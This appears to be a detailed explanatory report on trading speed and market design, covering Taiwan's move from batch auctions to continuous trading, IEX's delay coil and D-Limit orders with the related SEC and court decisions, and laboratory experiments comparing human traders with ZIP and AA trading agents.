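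They split the cost of trading into price impact and the realized spread. Suppose an investor buys at NTD 10.010 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is NTD 10.000, and 15 seconds later the midpoint is NTD 10.004. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price paid and the first midpoint, or NTD 0.020. Price impact is twice the later rise in the midpoint, or NTD 0.008, and measures adverse selection, the seller's loss from trading just before the price moved. The remaining NTD 0.012 is the realized spread, which covers the seller's profit and the costs of equipment and holding shares.

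| | Average before the switch | Change relative to Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 basis points | +36.4% |
| Realized spread | 17.73 basis points | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | 22.38 basis points | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread | 23.05 basis points | +13.3% |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | 428,000 | −3.4% |
| Daily price range | 1.6% | +5.4% |
| Shares traded per day | 11.55 million | +5.8% |

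The model of races for stale quotes predicts this large rise in price impact. If races caused the whole rise, they would account for about 27% of price impact under continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues cite 33% for London.

Total costs rose by much less, because the realized spread fell. Firms that quote prices could now sell unwanted shares at once instead of waiting up to five seconds, and they could spread their fixed costs over more trades. More firms may also have been competing to quote. The London estimate leaves out such changes, which is one reason ending races might save investors less than 17%. Taiwan's minimum price steps may have mattered too. In one of the study's examples, the best bid is NTD 297.50 and the best offer is NTD 298.00, which is a single step, so the spread could not have been narrower.

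Changes in price impact and the realized spread should add up to the change in total costs, but the estimates in the table don't quite do so. Price impact rose by about 1.7 basis points and the realized spread fell by about 1.9, which would leave total costs slightly lower instead of 5% higher. The researchers estimated each change separately, using rescaled data, so some mismatch is unsurprising. The simple averages for Taiwan do add up, with total costs rising from 22.4 basis points before the switch to 23.5 after it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise in adverse selection than for the rise in total costs.

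Either way, the effect on one person is small. For someone who buys NTD 100,000 of shares and later sells them, a 5.1% increase comes to about NTD 11, compared with NTD 300 for Taiwan's tax on the sale.

Trading costs rose most in the most heavily traded third of the companies. Price impact increased by 39% there and by 33% in the least traded third, where a fall in the realized spread completely offset the increase. Races probably start more often in heavily traded shares because there are more price changes to react to. Even the least traded third consisted of large companies, so the study provides no evidence about small ones.

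More accurate prices might have justified the higher cost of faster trading, but the evidence that accuracy improved was mixed. The researchers measured how predictable each share's next price movement was and how quickly its price responded to movements in the whole market. One of their four main measures improved, and the other three showed no significant change. Over other time spans, some measures improved and others got worse.

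The comparison with Korea can't account for everything specific to Taiwan. Shortly before the switch, a government fund promised up to NTD 500 billion to support share prices, and regulators tightened the rules on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall). If these measures were still affecting trading in the summer, their effects are part of the measured difference. The results held up when the researchers added back the months they had left out. But the data don't identify who was trading, so they provide evidence about fast and slow firms and what investors paid on average, but not about people trading by hand specifically.

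### Citadel Securities and the comparison with Hong Kong

Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch. The company is a market maker, as The TRADE notes. It earns money by quoting prices to buy and sell, so it has a commercial interest in how exchanges match orders. The paper compares Taiwan with Hong Kong over the year before and the year after the switch, and credits continuous trading with 15% more volume, more than twice as many shares on offer, 18% lower volatility and investor savings of NTD 550 million to NTD 1.36 billion a year.

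Citadel Securities' volume figure is closer to the academic one than it looks. Trading rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and Citadel Securities subtracted one from the other to get 15 percentage points. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 instead shows that Taiwan's trading rose about 8% relative to Hong Kong's, not far from the 5.8% that Indriawan and colleagues found. Both sides agree that volume went up, but Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit and the academics think much of the extra volume came from latency arbitrage.

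Citadel Securities' estimate of the savings is less convincing. The company had no published spread for the auction period, so it used the average size of price movements over two minutes instead. This fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%, and the company multiplied the difference by the value of a year's trading. But price movements can shrink for reasons unrelated to the cost of trading, such as quieter news. Indriawan and colleagues measured the spread much more directly, using the unfilled orders that the exchange published after every auction. Even if Citadel Securities' estimate is right, the savings are small, between NTD 0.80 and NTD 2 on a trade of NTD 100,000.

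Citadel Securities calculated the 18% fall in volatility by combining a 5.5% fall in Taiwan with a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong. This assumes that Taiwan's volatility would have risen by the same percentage as Hong Kong's without the switch, although Hong Kong's was initially only about a fifth as high. Indriawan and colleagues found that Taiwan's volatility rose relative to Korea's. They measured the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, so price movements may have become smaller over two minutes but larger over a whole day.

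The increase in shares on offer is the best evidence for continuous trading. The quantity available at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 shares to 1.3 million, with no similar change in Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues found a slight fall, but they counted only shares at the best price. A fund with a large order has to trade at several prices, so it could benefit from the extra shares beyond the best price. Some of the increase may reflect how the two systems display orders. In batch auctions, orders sent during an interval stay hidden until it ends, so the published list would have understated how many shares were available.

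Citadel Securities also has practical objections to auctions. Traders don't know whether they have traded until the auction ends. And if an exchange ignores arrival order and divides scarce shares in proportion to order size, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want.

The academic study is more convincing on costs because it matches individual companies, adjusts for differences in trading conditions and tests several periods. Steinert (2022) repeats the company's case in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, published in the magazine of the World Federation of Exchanges, and concludes that "both retail and institutional investors" benefited. Neither analysis measured the two groups separately.

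### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

Exchanges charge fees on trades, so a design that increases trading brings in more money even if some of the trades come from fast firms taking stale quotes. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, a later version of the Taiwan study, reports that some other trading disappeared after the switch but that arbitrage added more than was lost (abstract in a University of Technology Sydney seminar announcement, 2022). An exchange that moved to batch auctions would probably lose fees straight away, while most of the benefit from lower adverse selection would go to its customers.

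Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) examine this problem in a theory of competition between exchanges. They conclude that exchanges' own incentives may not lead them to the best design for investors, and Indriawan and colleagues take the Taiwan results as support for this. Exchanges have high fixed costs, which makes it harder for them to give up revenue. Taiwan's government also had a stake in trading volume. It collects 0.3% of the value of most share sales, and Tseng observes that regulators treat turnover as a measure of their own performance.

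There are other explanations besides revenue. Foreign investors owned about 40% of Taiwanese shares in 2020 and were used to continuous trading elsewhere. Batching is also more awkward when the same shares trade on several exchanges, because traders who dislike waiting can go to a rival. In the United States, the exchange operator Cboe won approval in 2021 for a plan to hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Letting customers choose between the two makes the auctions less risky for Cboe but also allows the speed race to continue.

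### Small orders, closing auctions and trading at night

Taiwan still uses batch auctions for small orders. Shares normally trade there in units of 1,000. *Intraday odd-lot trading to start with regular session from Dec. 7* (Tseng and Huang, 2026) reports that one unit of the chipmaker TSMC cost NTD 2.41 million, or about $75,500, in August 2026. Since October 2020, people have been able to buy smaller quantities during the day in a separate market. The exchange chose auctions for this market mainly to help investors tell the two markets apart, according to the Taipei Times (2020), and did not specifically discuss how fast people can react when it explained the choice. By October 2024, the separate market made up about 0.86% of trading by value, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange.

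These auctions are also becoming more frequent. The Taiwan Stock Exchange cut the interval between them from one minute to five seconds in 2024, according to its *Annual Report*. It now proposes an interval of one second, which could take effect in July 2027 if regulators approve, Taiwan News reports. A person who reacts to news two seconds later than a program would miss the program's auction about 3% of the time with one-minute intervals and 40% of the time with five-second intervals. With one-second intervals, the person would always be two auctions late. How much this costs small investors depends on how many fast traders participate in such a small market.

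The exchange also kept its opening and closing auctions. The closing auction collects orders for five minutes, so a person who needs 30 seconds to respond misses only news that breaks in the last 30 seconds. Investors on Euronext Amsterdam have moved a growing share of their trading into the close, as described earlier, but Taiwan's experience was less encouraging. Research that Tseng cites found that after the exchange introduced its closing auction in 2002, prices became steadier but trading became harder, and some investors placed their orders earlier to avoid the auction. In *A rare move*, Chang, Chou and Yang (2020) studied the opposite change, from a closing auction to continuous trading, and found that spreads and volatility rose in the final minutes.

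A market that closes overnight also works rather like a batch auction. Share trading in Taiwan stops at 1:30 p.m. and starts again at 9 a.m. the next day. If news breaks at 2 a.m., a program that reads it immediately and a person who reads it over breakfast can both get their orders into the opening auction.

Round-the-clock trading would remove this protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission scheduled a public discussion for 17 September 2026 on how to introduce it while protecting investors, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Announces Roundtable on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading* (2026). Taiwan is moving more cautiously; the exchange's chairman discussed longer hours in a Taipei Times (2026) interview, but the head of the financial regulator has called a two-hour extension "not a priority." Futures traders already have a night session, which accounts for more than 35% of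 volume on the Taiwan Futures Exchange, its chairman writes in *Connecting Markets Beyond Time* (Wu, 2025). Since January 2024, the session has included futures on individual companies, so some traders can act on overnight news hours before the shares open.

Longer hours make it easier for people who work during the day or live in another time zone to take part. They also leave a sleeping person seven or eight hours behind anyone with a program running, and an order left open overnight can trade at a stale price long before its owner wakes. Hourly auctions would protect people who are slow to react while awake, but a sleeping person would still need the order to expire in the evening or a program to watch it.

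## IEX and other exchanges that delay orders

An exchange can reduce the advantage of speed while keeping trading continuous by deliberately delaying some or all of the messages it receives. This delay is called a speed bump. The best-known example, the American stock exchange IEX, delays orders by 350 microseconds, about 1/650 of the time a person takes to press a button in response to a signal. In the third quarter of 2026, IEX had about 8.5% of the trading on American exchanges and just over 4% of all American share trading, according to the clearing house OCC (2026).

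### How the delay protects a waiting order

The delay comes from a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable between the point where brokers connect to IEX and the computers that match orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the arrangement in its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020). New orders, cancellations and the exchange's replies pass through the coil, but prices arriving from other exchanges bypass it. IEX can also change the price of certain waiting orders within its own system, without sending a message through the coil.

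Suppose a pension fund has a pegged order on IEX, an order whose price IEX keeps in line with the best price on other exchanges. The fund is bidding $10.00 when the best bid elsewhere falls to $9.99.

| Microseconds after the change | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The best bid on the other exchanges falls to $9.99 |
| 200 | A fast trader's order to sell at $10.00 reaches the coil |
| 220 | The new price reaches IEX, which lowers the fund's bid to $9.99 |
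| 550 | The fast trader's order leaves the coil and finds no bid at $10.00 |

These times are invented but realistic. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) notes in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* that messages between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey take 185 to 341 microseconds. Without the coil, the fast trader would have won by 20 microseconds.

Nobody at the pension fund did anything during the race, and the delay would not have helped if they had tried. Let R be the time the owner of a waiting order needs to get a cancellation to the exchange, T the time a fast trader needs to get an order there, and E the time the exchange needs to reprice the waiting order itself. With a delay of D, the waiting order escapes under these conditions:

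No delay: R < T

Delay on everyone: R + D < T + D, which is the same as R < T

Delay only on orders that take an offer: R < T + D

Delay on everyone, with the exchange repricing: E < T + D

A person's reaction time, R, is at least 230,000 microseconds, so someone cancelling by hand loses in the first two cases and would need a delay of almost a quarter of a second in the third. In the last case, the person's reaction time does not affect the result. The SEC noted that the coil by itself did not protect orders with a fixed price, because IEX had no instruction to change their prices.

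### D-Limit orders

At first, IEX repriced only hidden orders, which don't appear on the public list. In 2019 it proposed the D-Limit order, which can be public. Repricing an order after the best price elsewhere has changed may be too late, so IEX predicts the change by applying a published formula, the crumbling quote indicator, to quotes on other exchanges. The indicator might turn on, for example, when bids at $10.00 are disappearing from one exchange after another. It stays on for up to two milliseconds.

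When IEX's predictive signal turns on, the exchange lowers a D-Limit bid of $10.00 to $9.99, or raises an offer to sell by a cent. The order joins the back of the queue at its new price. It doesn't return to its old price if the prediction was wrong, so its owner can miss a trade because of a false alarm. IEX notifies the broker, who can send a new order. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2023) approved an optional "cancel or re-price" function.

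D-Limit is a simple form of delegation. The owner chooses a price in advance and accepts that the exchange may move the order a cent away from it, so no one has to watch the market. An individual can benefit as much as a trading firm if the individual's broker offers this kind of order.

### Delays on takers and random delays

The exchange operator Cboe proposed a different design for its EDGA exchange in 2019. It would have delayed orders that could trade immediately by up to four milliseconds, while letting the owners of waiting orders cancel or change them without delay. A Cboe executive told Markets Media, in *Everything Slow Is New Again*, that four milliseconds was the difference between sending a message by microwave and by standard fibre. The delay would therefore have helped firms using standard fibre compete with firms using microwave links, but a person would need a delay more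 than 50 times as long.

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. It exempted orders that could not trade on arrival and could only wait in the order book.

Random delays can remove most of the advantage of a small lead. Suppose an exchange delays each order by an independent random amount, drawn uniformly from a range of width w. A trader who is ahead of a rival by δ < w still loses with probability (1 − δ/w)²/2. With a range of two milliseconds, a trader who is 10 microseconds ahead loses 49.5% of the time, and one who is a full millisecond ahead loses 12.5%. A person who is a quarter of a second behind still never wins. Random delays can also favor firms that send more orders, since a firm that sends ten copies of an order has a better chance of drawing a short delay.

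| Design | Which messages wait | Delay | Who updates a stale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX pegged orders | All orders and cancellations | 350 microseconds | IEX, after prices change elsewhere |
| IEX D-Limit orders | All orders and cancellations | 350 microseconds | IEX, when its formula predicts a change |
| Cboe EDGA (proposed) | Orders that would trade at once | Up to 4 milliseconds | The owner |
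| TSX Alpha (2015) | All except orders that can only wait | 1–3 milliseconds, random | The owner |

### Evidence from IEX and Canada

To support D-Limit, IEX gave the SEC data from September 2019. The crumbling quote indicator was on for an average of 1.64 seconds a day in each stock, or 0.007% of trading hours. Yet 33.7% of orders seeking an immediate trade arrived during that time, as did 24% of trading against IEX's public quotes. Giving more weight to heavily traded stocks raises the average to 5.9 seconds, or 0.025% of trading hours.

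IEX also found that firms trading for themselves were more likely to trade against waiting orders while the indicator was on, and brokers acting for customers were more likely to do so at other times. We would expect this if fast firms were taking stale quotes. But a large order sent to many exchanges can itself make quotes disappear and turn the indicator on, so some of the trading may have caused the signal instead of exploiting it. The figures also predate D-Limit, so we can't tell from them whether it lowered investors' costs.

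In 2016 the SEC promised to study deliberate delays within two years, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), by SEC economist Edwin Hu, examined IEX's change from a private trading venue to an exchange and found no overall harm to the market. IEX already used its delay coil as a private venue, so the finding applies to bringing a delayed exchange into the national system rather than adding a delay to an existing exchange.

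Two studies of TSX Alpha reached different conclusions about whether its delay moved costs to other exchanges. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that it did. A large order often trades on several exchanges, and firms quoting on Alpha could see the trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes before the delayed part of the order arrived. These firms lost less to adverse selection, while firms on other exchanges lost more and charged more to compensate. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by economists at the Bank of Canada and Canada's investment regulator, found no evidence that trading costs changed across the market as a whole. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the delay's effect is harder to isolate. All of this evidence concerns trading firms and average costs, not people trading by hand.

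### The SEC's decisions on IEX and Cboe

American regulators had to decide whether other exchanges must honour a delayed quote. Rule 611, the trade-through rule, requires exchanges to have policies to prevent trades at worse prices than the best protected quote on any other exchange. To be protected, a quote must be available "immediately". The SEC registered IEX as an exchange on 17 June 2016 and ruled that a very small delay still counts as immediate. Other venues then had to honour IEX's prices, as Markets Media's *SEC Approves IEX Proposal to Launch National Exchange* (2016) reports.

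Cboe didn't ask for this protection for EDGA, so other exchanges could have ignored its quotes. The SEC still rejected the plan in February 2020. It explained in its *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) that an exchange may treat traders differently but must show that the difference is fair, which Cboe had not done. According to CFO, asset managers and Citadel Securities had opposed the plan. CFO also quotes the SEC's finding that Cboe hadn't shown why four milliseconds was enough to protect a wide range of participants.

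Six months later the SEC approved D-Limit, and Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in July 2022. Judge Walker (2022), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, accepted the SEC's reasons for treating the two plans differently. IEX, unlike Cboe, had produced evidence of latency arbitrage on its own exchange. Cboe's delay was also about 11 times as long, applied only to takers, and would have let owners of orders change their prices at any time of day. On IEX, a fixed formula changes the prices of D-Limit orders during a tiny part of the day.

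Citadel also argued that a deliberate delay, however short, could never count as "immediate". Walker replied that the word refers to how long a delay lasts, whether or not it is deliberate, and that IEX operates as if it were 38 miles farther away.

In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611 (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). An official expects a final decision in early 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). If the rule is repealed, IEX would have to attract orders that the rule now directs to it.

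### IEX's options exchange

IEX opened a second exchange, for options, on 2 October 2026. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options. When one share's price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option quotes, and other traders can snipe any that it updates too late.

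The new exchange uses the same 350-microsecond delay and a formula based on quotes from eleven other exchanges. If the formula predicts a price change that would hurt a market maker, IEX cancels or reprices the quote. Only market makers can use this protection, and it is optional. Someone who posts an option order through a broker and stops watching it therefore doesn't get the automatic repricing that D-Limit offers for shares.

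The SEC approved the exchange in September 2025, and Citadel challenged that decision too. A federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. The evidence was weaker than for D-Limit because the exchange had not opened, so it had no trading data. The SEC relied instead on its experience with shares and on comments from the industry. Five market makers described latency arbitrage as a common and costly problem. One reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses, and another, Volant Trading, had left the business.

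Rosenbaum also cites the London study's estimate of $5 billion a year, which covers shares but not options. IEX pointed out that the number of options market makers had fallen and that their spreads had nearly doubled in a decade, though both could have other causes. The court asked only whether the SEC had acted reasonably on the evidence it had. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* describes the ruling as deferring to the agency on both the problem and the proposed solution. The new exchange's trading records could be a better test.

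### Objections to repricing

Citadel argued that IEX lets market makers "back away" from prices they have advertised. A trader sees an offer, sends an order to accept it, and may find the offer gone when the order leaves the coil. Rosenbaum answered that backing away means refusing a trade after the exchange has matched the two orders, and that no match can happen inside the coil. The market maker would have updated the price anyway, and IEX follows public rules when it updates the price sooner.

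That answers the legal question better than the practical one. A quote can disappear before an order reaches any exchange, but IEX's design makes this more likely when the quote is most attractive to a taker. The design is also one-sided, because IEX leaves a stale options price in place when the change would favour the market maker. How much this matters to ordinary investors depends on how often they trade at those moments. IEX estimated that the options protection would apply for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second, but could apply for up to 0.2%, or about 47 seconds, for certain options.

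Citadel reported that 15% of the orders it sent to IEX in May 2020 to fill individuals' purchases and sales arrived while the crumbling quote indicator was on. That is far more than we would expect by chance. The SEC replied that Citadel typically trades on IEX for its own account and trades separately with the customer's broker, so it controls when and how the orders reach IEX. The figure therefore doesn't show that individuals' own orders cluster in those moments. An investor who did miss a price by a cent would lose $1 on 100 shares.

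The complaint about favouring market makers is stronger for options than for shares. At the April 2026 hearing, Citadel's lawyer said the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The SEC defends the rule by saying that market makers supply more than 99% of the waiting orders and quotes in options, must keep quoting throughout the day, and will offer better prices if they lose less to snipers. The prediction about prices is reasonable, but investors benefit only if competition makes market makers pass on the savings. The SEC's defence also doesn't explain why an individual's waiting order couldn't have the same protection.

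Delays also complicate large trades. Suppose a broker wants 5,000 shares and finds 1,000 at $20.00 on each of five exchanges, including IEX. If the broker sends all five orders at once, the other four may trade while the IEX order is still in the coil. The disappearing offers could lead IEX's formula to predict a price rise and move a D-Limit offer to $20.01. The SEC's answer is that the broker can send the IEX order slightly earlier so that all five arrive together. Citadel objected that this adds complexity and risk, but brokers already allow for the distances between exchanges, so a fixed delay shouldn't be much harder to handle. A random delay would be harder, because the broker couldn't know when the order would arrive.

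### Paying to see the news first

A speed bump delays orders, so it does little about a head start in receiving the information that prompts them. In July 2026, Trump Media, which owns the social network Truth Social, announced a paid service called Truth API. It delivers posts from the network's ten most influential accounts, which would include Donald Trump's, faster than ordinary phone notifications. The company said the service was for organizations such as algorithmic trading firms, and its interim chief executive said "markets already move on Truth Social posts", according to an article on Techdirt's *high frequency trading* page.

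Suppose a subscriber receives a post about tariffs half a second before everyone else, and the subscriber's program sends orders to buy shares in a steel company, timed to reach every exchange at once. IEX's formula uses prices on other exchanges, not the post, and those prices haven't moved yet. The indicator is therefore still off when the orders leave the coil, and waiting sellers trade at the old price. IEX can protect only the orders that remain once the subscriber's buying has started to move prices elsewhere.

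If only takers were delayed, the delay would have to exceed the subscriber's half-second lead for even an equally fast firm without a subscription to cancel in time. With batch auctions every five seconds, the same lead would matter for about 10% of posts, and with hourly auctions for about 0.01%. The more direct remedy is for the publisher to release posts to everyone at the same moment. No one could then buy early access, though people would still need time to read the posts.

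## Laboratory markets where people trade against software

Exchange records rarely show which orders came from a person trading by hand. In a laboratory, researchers know which traders are people and can set the software's speed. The programs in most of these experiments act between ten times a second and once every ten seconds, while a person has to read a screen, choose a price and enter it. This gap resembles an individual investor's situation much more closely than a race over microseconds does.

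### How the experiments measure success

Most of the experiments use a continuous double auction, which matches buyers and sellers much as a stock exchange's order book does. The economist Vernon Smith developed the laboratory version in the early 1960s. He gave each trader a private limit, which was the most a buyer could pay for a unit or the least a seller could accept. Traders keep the difference between their limit and the price they trade at, and researchers usually pay them more real money if they do well.

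Suppose three buyers will pay at most $10, $8 and $6, and three sellers will accept at least $2, $4 and $6. Supply matches demand at $6, the equilibrium price. If everyone trades at $6, the buyers gain $4, $2 and nothing, and so do the sellers. The total gain, or surplus, is $12. If the first two buyers instead pay the first two sellers $7 each, the total is still $12, but the sellers get $8 and the buyers get $4.

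A group's efficiency is what it earned divided by what it would have earned at the equilibrium price. In the second case the market as a whole is 100% efficient, the sellers are 133% efficient and the buyers 67%. A group that scores above 100% has therefore taken earnings that other traders would have had at the equilibrium price.

Many of the experiments use a trading program called Zero Intelligence Plus (ZIP). In 1993 the economists Gode and Sunder showed that programs choosing prices at random, but never trading at a loss, could produce markets about as efficient as those with human traders. The computer scientist Dave Cliff found that prices in such markets settled at equilibrium only for some patterns of supply and demand, so in 1997 he created ZIP by adding a simple form of learning.

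A ZIP seller with a minimum price of $2.00 and a profit margin of 10% asks for $2.20, as De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011) explain in *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*. A ZIP buyer with a maximum price of $2.00 and the same margin bids $1.80. The seller's program raises its margin if units are selling for more than $2.20, and lowers its margin if $2.20 is too high to attract a buyer. Cliff, who designed ZIP, was looking for the simplest program that would trade like a person and did not intend it to outperform people.

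The ZIP trading algorithm needs so little calculation that it could act far faster than people could follow. Researchers therefore make each agent wait a set time between actions, and vary its speed by changing that time.

### IBM's agents outearn people

Researchers at IBM ran the first experiments of this kind. In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) put equal numbers of people and agents in the same market. The researchers used two trading programs as agents, ZIP and MGD. MGD estimates from recent trading how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected gain.

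In five of the six experiments, the agents acted about once a second and also whenever anyone made an offer or a trade. In the sixth, ZIP agents acted about every five seconds, and sooner only after a trade. Across the six experiments, people averaged 87.6% efficiency and agents 102.6%, and the agents earned about 41% more. Prices also stayed away from equilibrium, where markets of only people or only agents normally settle.

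The agents outperformed the people in all six experiments, including the slow one. Speed may have added to their lead, but one slow session is too little evidence to say by how much. The agents might also have won simply because they were more consistent.

People may trade differently when they know software is present. De Luca and colleagues describe 18 sessions run by Grossklags and Schmidt, six with people only, six with software agents the people knew about and six with agents they didn't know about. The agents followed a simple arbitrage strategy. Markets were more efficient than the human-only ones when people knew about the agents, and less efficient when they didn't. This is some support for telling people when they are trading with software, though people don't necessarily make more money in a more efficient market.

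### Slowing the agents down in Bristol

Researchers at the University of Bristol found that IBM's result depended partly on how the market supplied goods. In the traditional design, everyone receives new units to trade at the start of each period. When the researchers released units gradually, people outperformed ZIP and a newer program called AA (Adaptive Aggressive), which also adjusts how eagerly it trades. The researchers wondered whether the agents would win if they were faster.

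For *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues ran seven 20-minute markets in 2011, each with six people and six AA agents. The 42 people were mostly postgraduates in analytical subjects other than finance. The agents acted every 0.1 seconds in three markets and every 10 seconds in the other four. Prices settled closer to equilibrium with the slow agents. In these markets, slowing the agents raised people's efficiency from 90.6% to 96.3% and left the agents' own efficiency about the same.

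A larger experiment in March 2012 did not reproduce the result. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) reports 23 usable ten-minute markets with 24 students, who took turns in different trading roles.

| Time between an agent's actions | People's efficiency, 2011 | Agents' efficiency, 2011 | People's efficiency, 2012 | Agents' efficiency, 2012 |
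|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 90.6% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| 1 second | Not tested | Not tested | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| 5 seconds | Not tested | Not tested | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| 10 seconds | 96.3% | 95.7% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

The 2012 agents earned about 1.3% more than people overall, but the differences between speeds were too small to distinguish from chance. Cartlidge and Cliff attribute the earlier result mainly to a bug. In 2011, the agents accepted the best available price whenever the gap between the best bid and the best offer was less than 15% of the price, so they often accepted poor deals. The researchers cut this threshold to 1% for 2012. The bug may not be the whole explanation, because the timing and values of the units also changed, and later research has cast some doubt on how much the threshold matters.

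The bug reduced people's efficiency only when the agents were fast. Cartlidge and Cliff suggest that fast agents traded mostly with one another, so their good and bad deals offset each other, while people had to trade at prices the bug had distorted. They report a similar pattern in a 2016 pilot study with ZIP agents that could make offers at a loss. Prices settled normally when the agents acted every 10 seconds but not when they acted every 0.1 seconds.

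If this explanation is right, slowing agents down matters most when they are badly programmed, because it gives people time to respond before the errors build up. Cartlidge and Cliff compare this to the case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that mistakenly released old test code in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They suspect that other traders could have absorbed more of the disruption if the program had been slower, but this is a guess about a single accident.

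### People trading with people, and machines with machines

Speed did affect who traded with whom. The Bristol markets had equal numbers of people and agents with matching limits, so about half of all trades should have been between two people or two agents. The proportion was significantly higher when agents acted every 0.1 seconds, but not significantly different from half when they acted every 1 or 10 seconds.

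Cartlidge and Cliff looked for this split because *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* argues that trading faster than humans can react happens in a separate, machine-only market. Their Bristol result is consistent with that idea, though the split grew gradually as agents got faster, and they call their evidence tentative.

Markets can also split into people trading with people and agents trading with agents when the agents are much slower. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) ran markets with three human buyers, three human sellers and the same numbers of ZIP agents. When the agents acted about once a second, 64% of trades were between two people or two agents. When they acted about every five seconds, 52% were.

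The timing of when units arrive probably explains why one-second agents caused a split here but not in Bristol. Peng and colleagues gave everyone their units at the start of each period, and in a typical session the fast agents traded with one another before people had started trading. In Bristol, units arrived every few seconds, so there was no single opening rush. An institution that releases everything at once, as a concert box office does, may therefore separate fast and slow participants more sharply than one that releases the same quantity over time.

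In the markets where 64% of trades were between traders of the same kind, people earned almost as much as agents (49.0% of the possible surplus, compared with 49.9%). People could still trade with each other on good terms because the units had fixed values and there were as many human buyers as sellers. In a stock market, people trading among themselves might use prices that news had already made out of date. These experiments can't test that, because the traders receive no news.

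### When fast agents give too much away

Peng and colleagues recruited 746 students at Wuhan University and divided them among 17 kinds of market. They ran each kind for at least eight sessions, each with eight trading periods of two and a half minutes. Students earned an average of 82.7 yuan (about $12) for a visit of up to two hours. Fast agents acted every 0.75 to 1.25 seconds and slow ones every 3.75 to 6.25 seconds.

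In the balanced markets, each person had an agent counterpart with identical limits. Fast agents earned more than people only as buyers, making 35.8 more units of experimental money per period than human buyers. That lead was about a fifth of the roughly 175 units a buyer would have earned at the equilibrium price. Fast sellers earned 29.2 units less than human sellers. Slow agents earned less than people in both roles, although the difference between sellers was small enough to be due to chance.

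Human buyers also improved with practice. They started well behind the fast agents, but the gap narrowed by about 9 units a period, a rate that would have closed it by the end of the eighth period. Twenty minutes of experience may therefore have been enough to offset the agents' advantage, at least against a program as simple as ZIP.

The fast agents did far worse when they all had the same role. Peng and colleagues tested markets with six buyers and six, two or one sellers, in which people played one side and ZIP agents played the other. The table compares these agents with people in the same role, in both cases trading against people.

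| Sellers in the market | Role | Surplus earned by people | By slow agents | By fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Sellers | 48.7% | 43.5% | 14.3% |
| Six | Buyers | 50.2% | 53.4% | 17.5% |
| Two | Sellers | 61.2% | 62.3% | 25.0% |
| Two | Buyers | 37.1% | 41.5% | 4.7% |
| One | Seller | 76.2% | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| One | Buyers | 18.3% | 17.4% | 2.0% |

The fast monopolist in this market sold at an average price of 242. In theory, it could have charged 305 and earned 89% of the surplus, and even with six competing sellers the equilibrium price would have been 260. People trading against fast agents sometimes came close to first-degree price discrimination, in which one side gets nearly the entire gain on every unit.

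Peng and colleagues think the fast agents conceded too quickly. An agent that acts every second has about 150 chances to change its price in a two-and-a-half-minute period, compared with 30 for one that acts every five seconds. If the people on the other side wait, the fast agent keeps improving its offer. In a balanced market, some of those offers go to other fast agents, but in an unbalanced market only people can accept them.

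The fast and slow agents differed in more than speed. Fast agents adjusted their prices after rejected offers as well as after trades, while slow agents ignored the rejections. Peng and colleagues copied this difference from Das and colleagues. Some of the fast agents' losses may therefore have come from responding to rejections rather than from speed, and separating the two causes would require an experiment that changed only the sleep time.

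Other research also suggests that patient agents can do better. In *The Strategic Impact of Pace in Double Auction Bargaining*, Gjerstad varied how often automated buyers and sellers made offers to people. According to Peng and colleagues, a 2007 paper by Gjerstad found that impatient agents did about as well as people and patient ones did best. But when Peng and colleagues replaced the people with fast ZIP agents in a simulation, a slow monopolist got higher prices than a fast one but sold fewer units and earned slightly less overall.

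Fast software that bargains badly may still harm people, because its bargaining can be improved. A program that can act every second can also wait, so it can be made more patient and keep a speed that people can't match. Programmers could fix much of ZIP's weakness by setting a minimum price or telling it to hold out for longer, and a language-model agent could follow the same instruction in plain English. ZIP is almost thirty years old, and a modern agent's owner has every reason to correct a habit that loses money.

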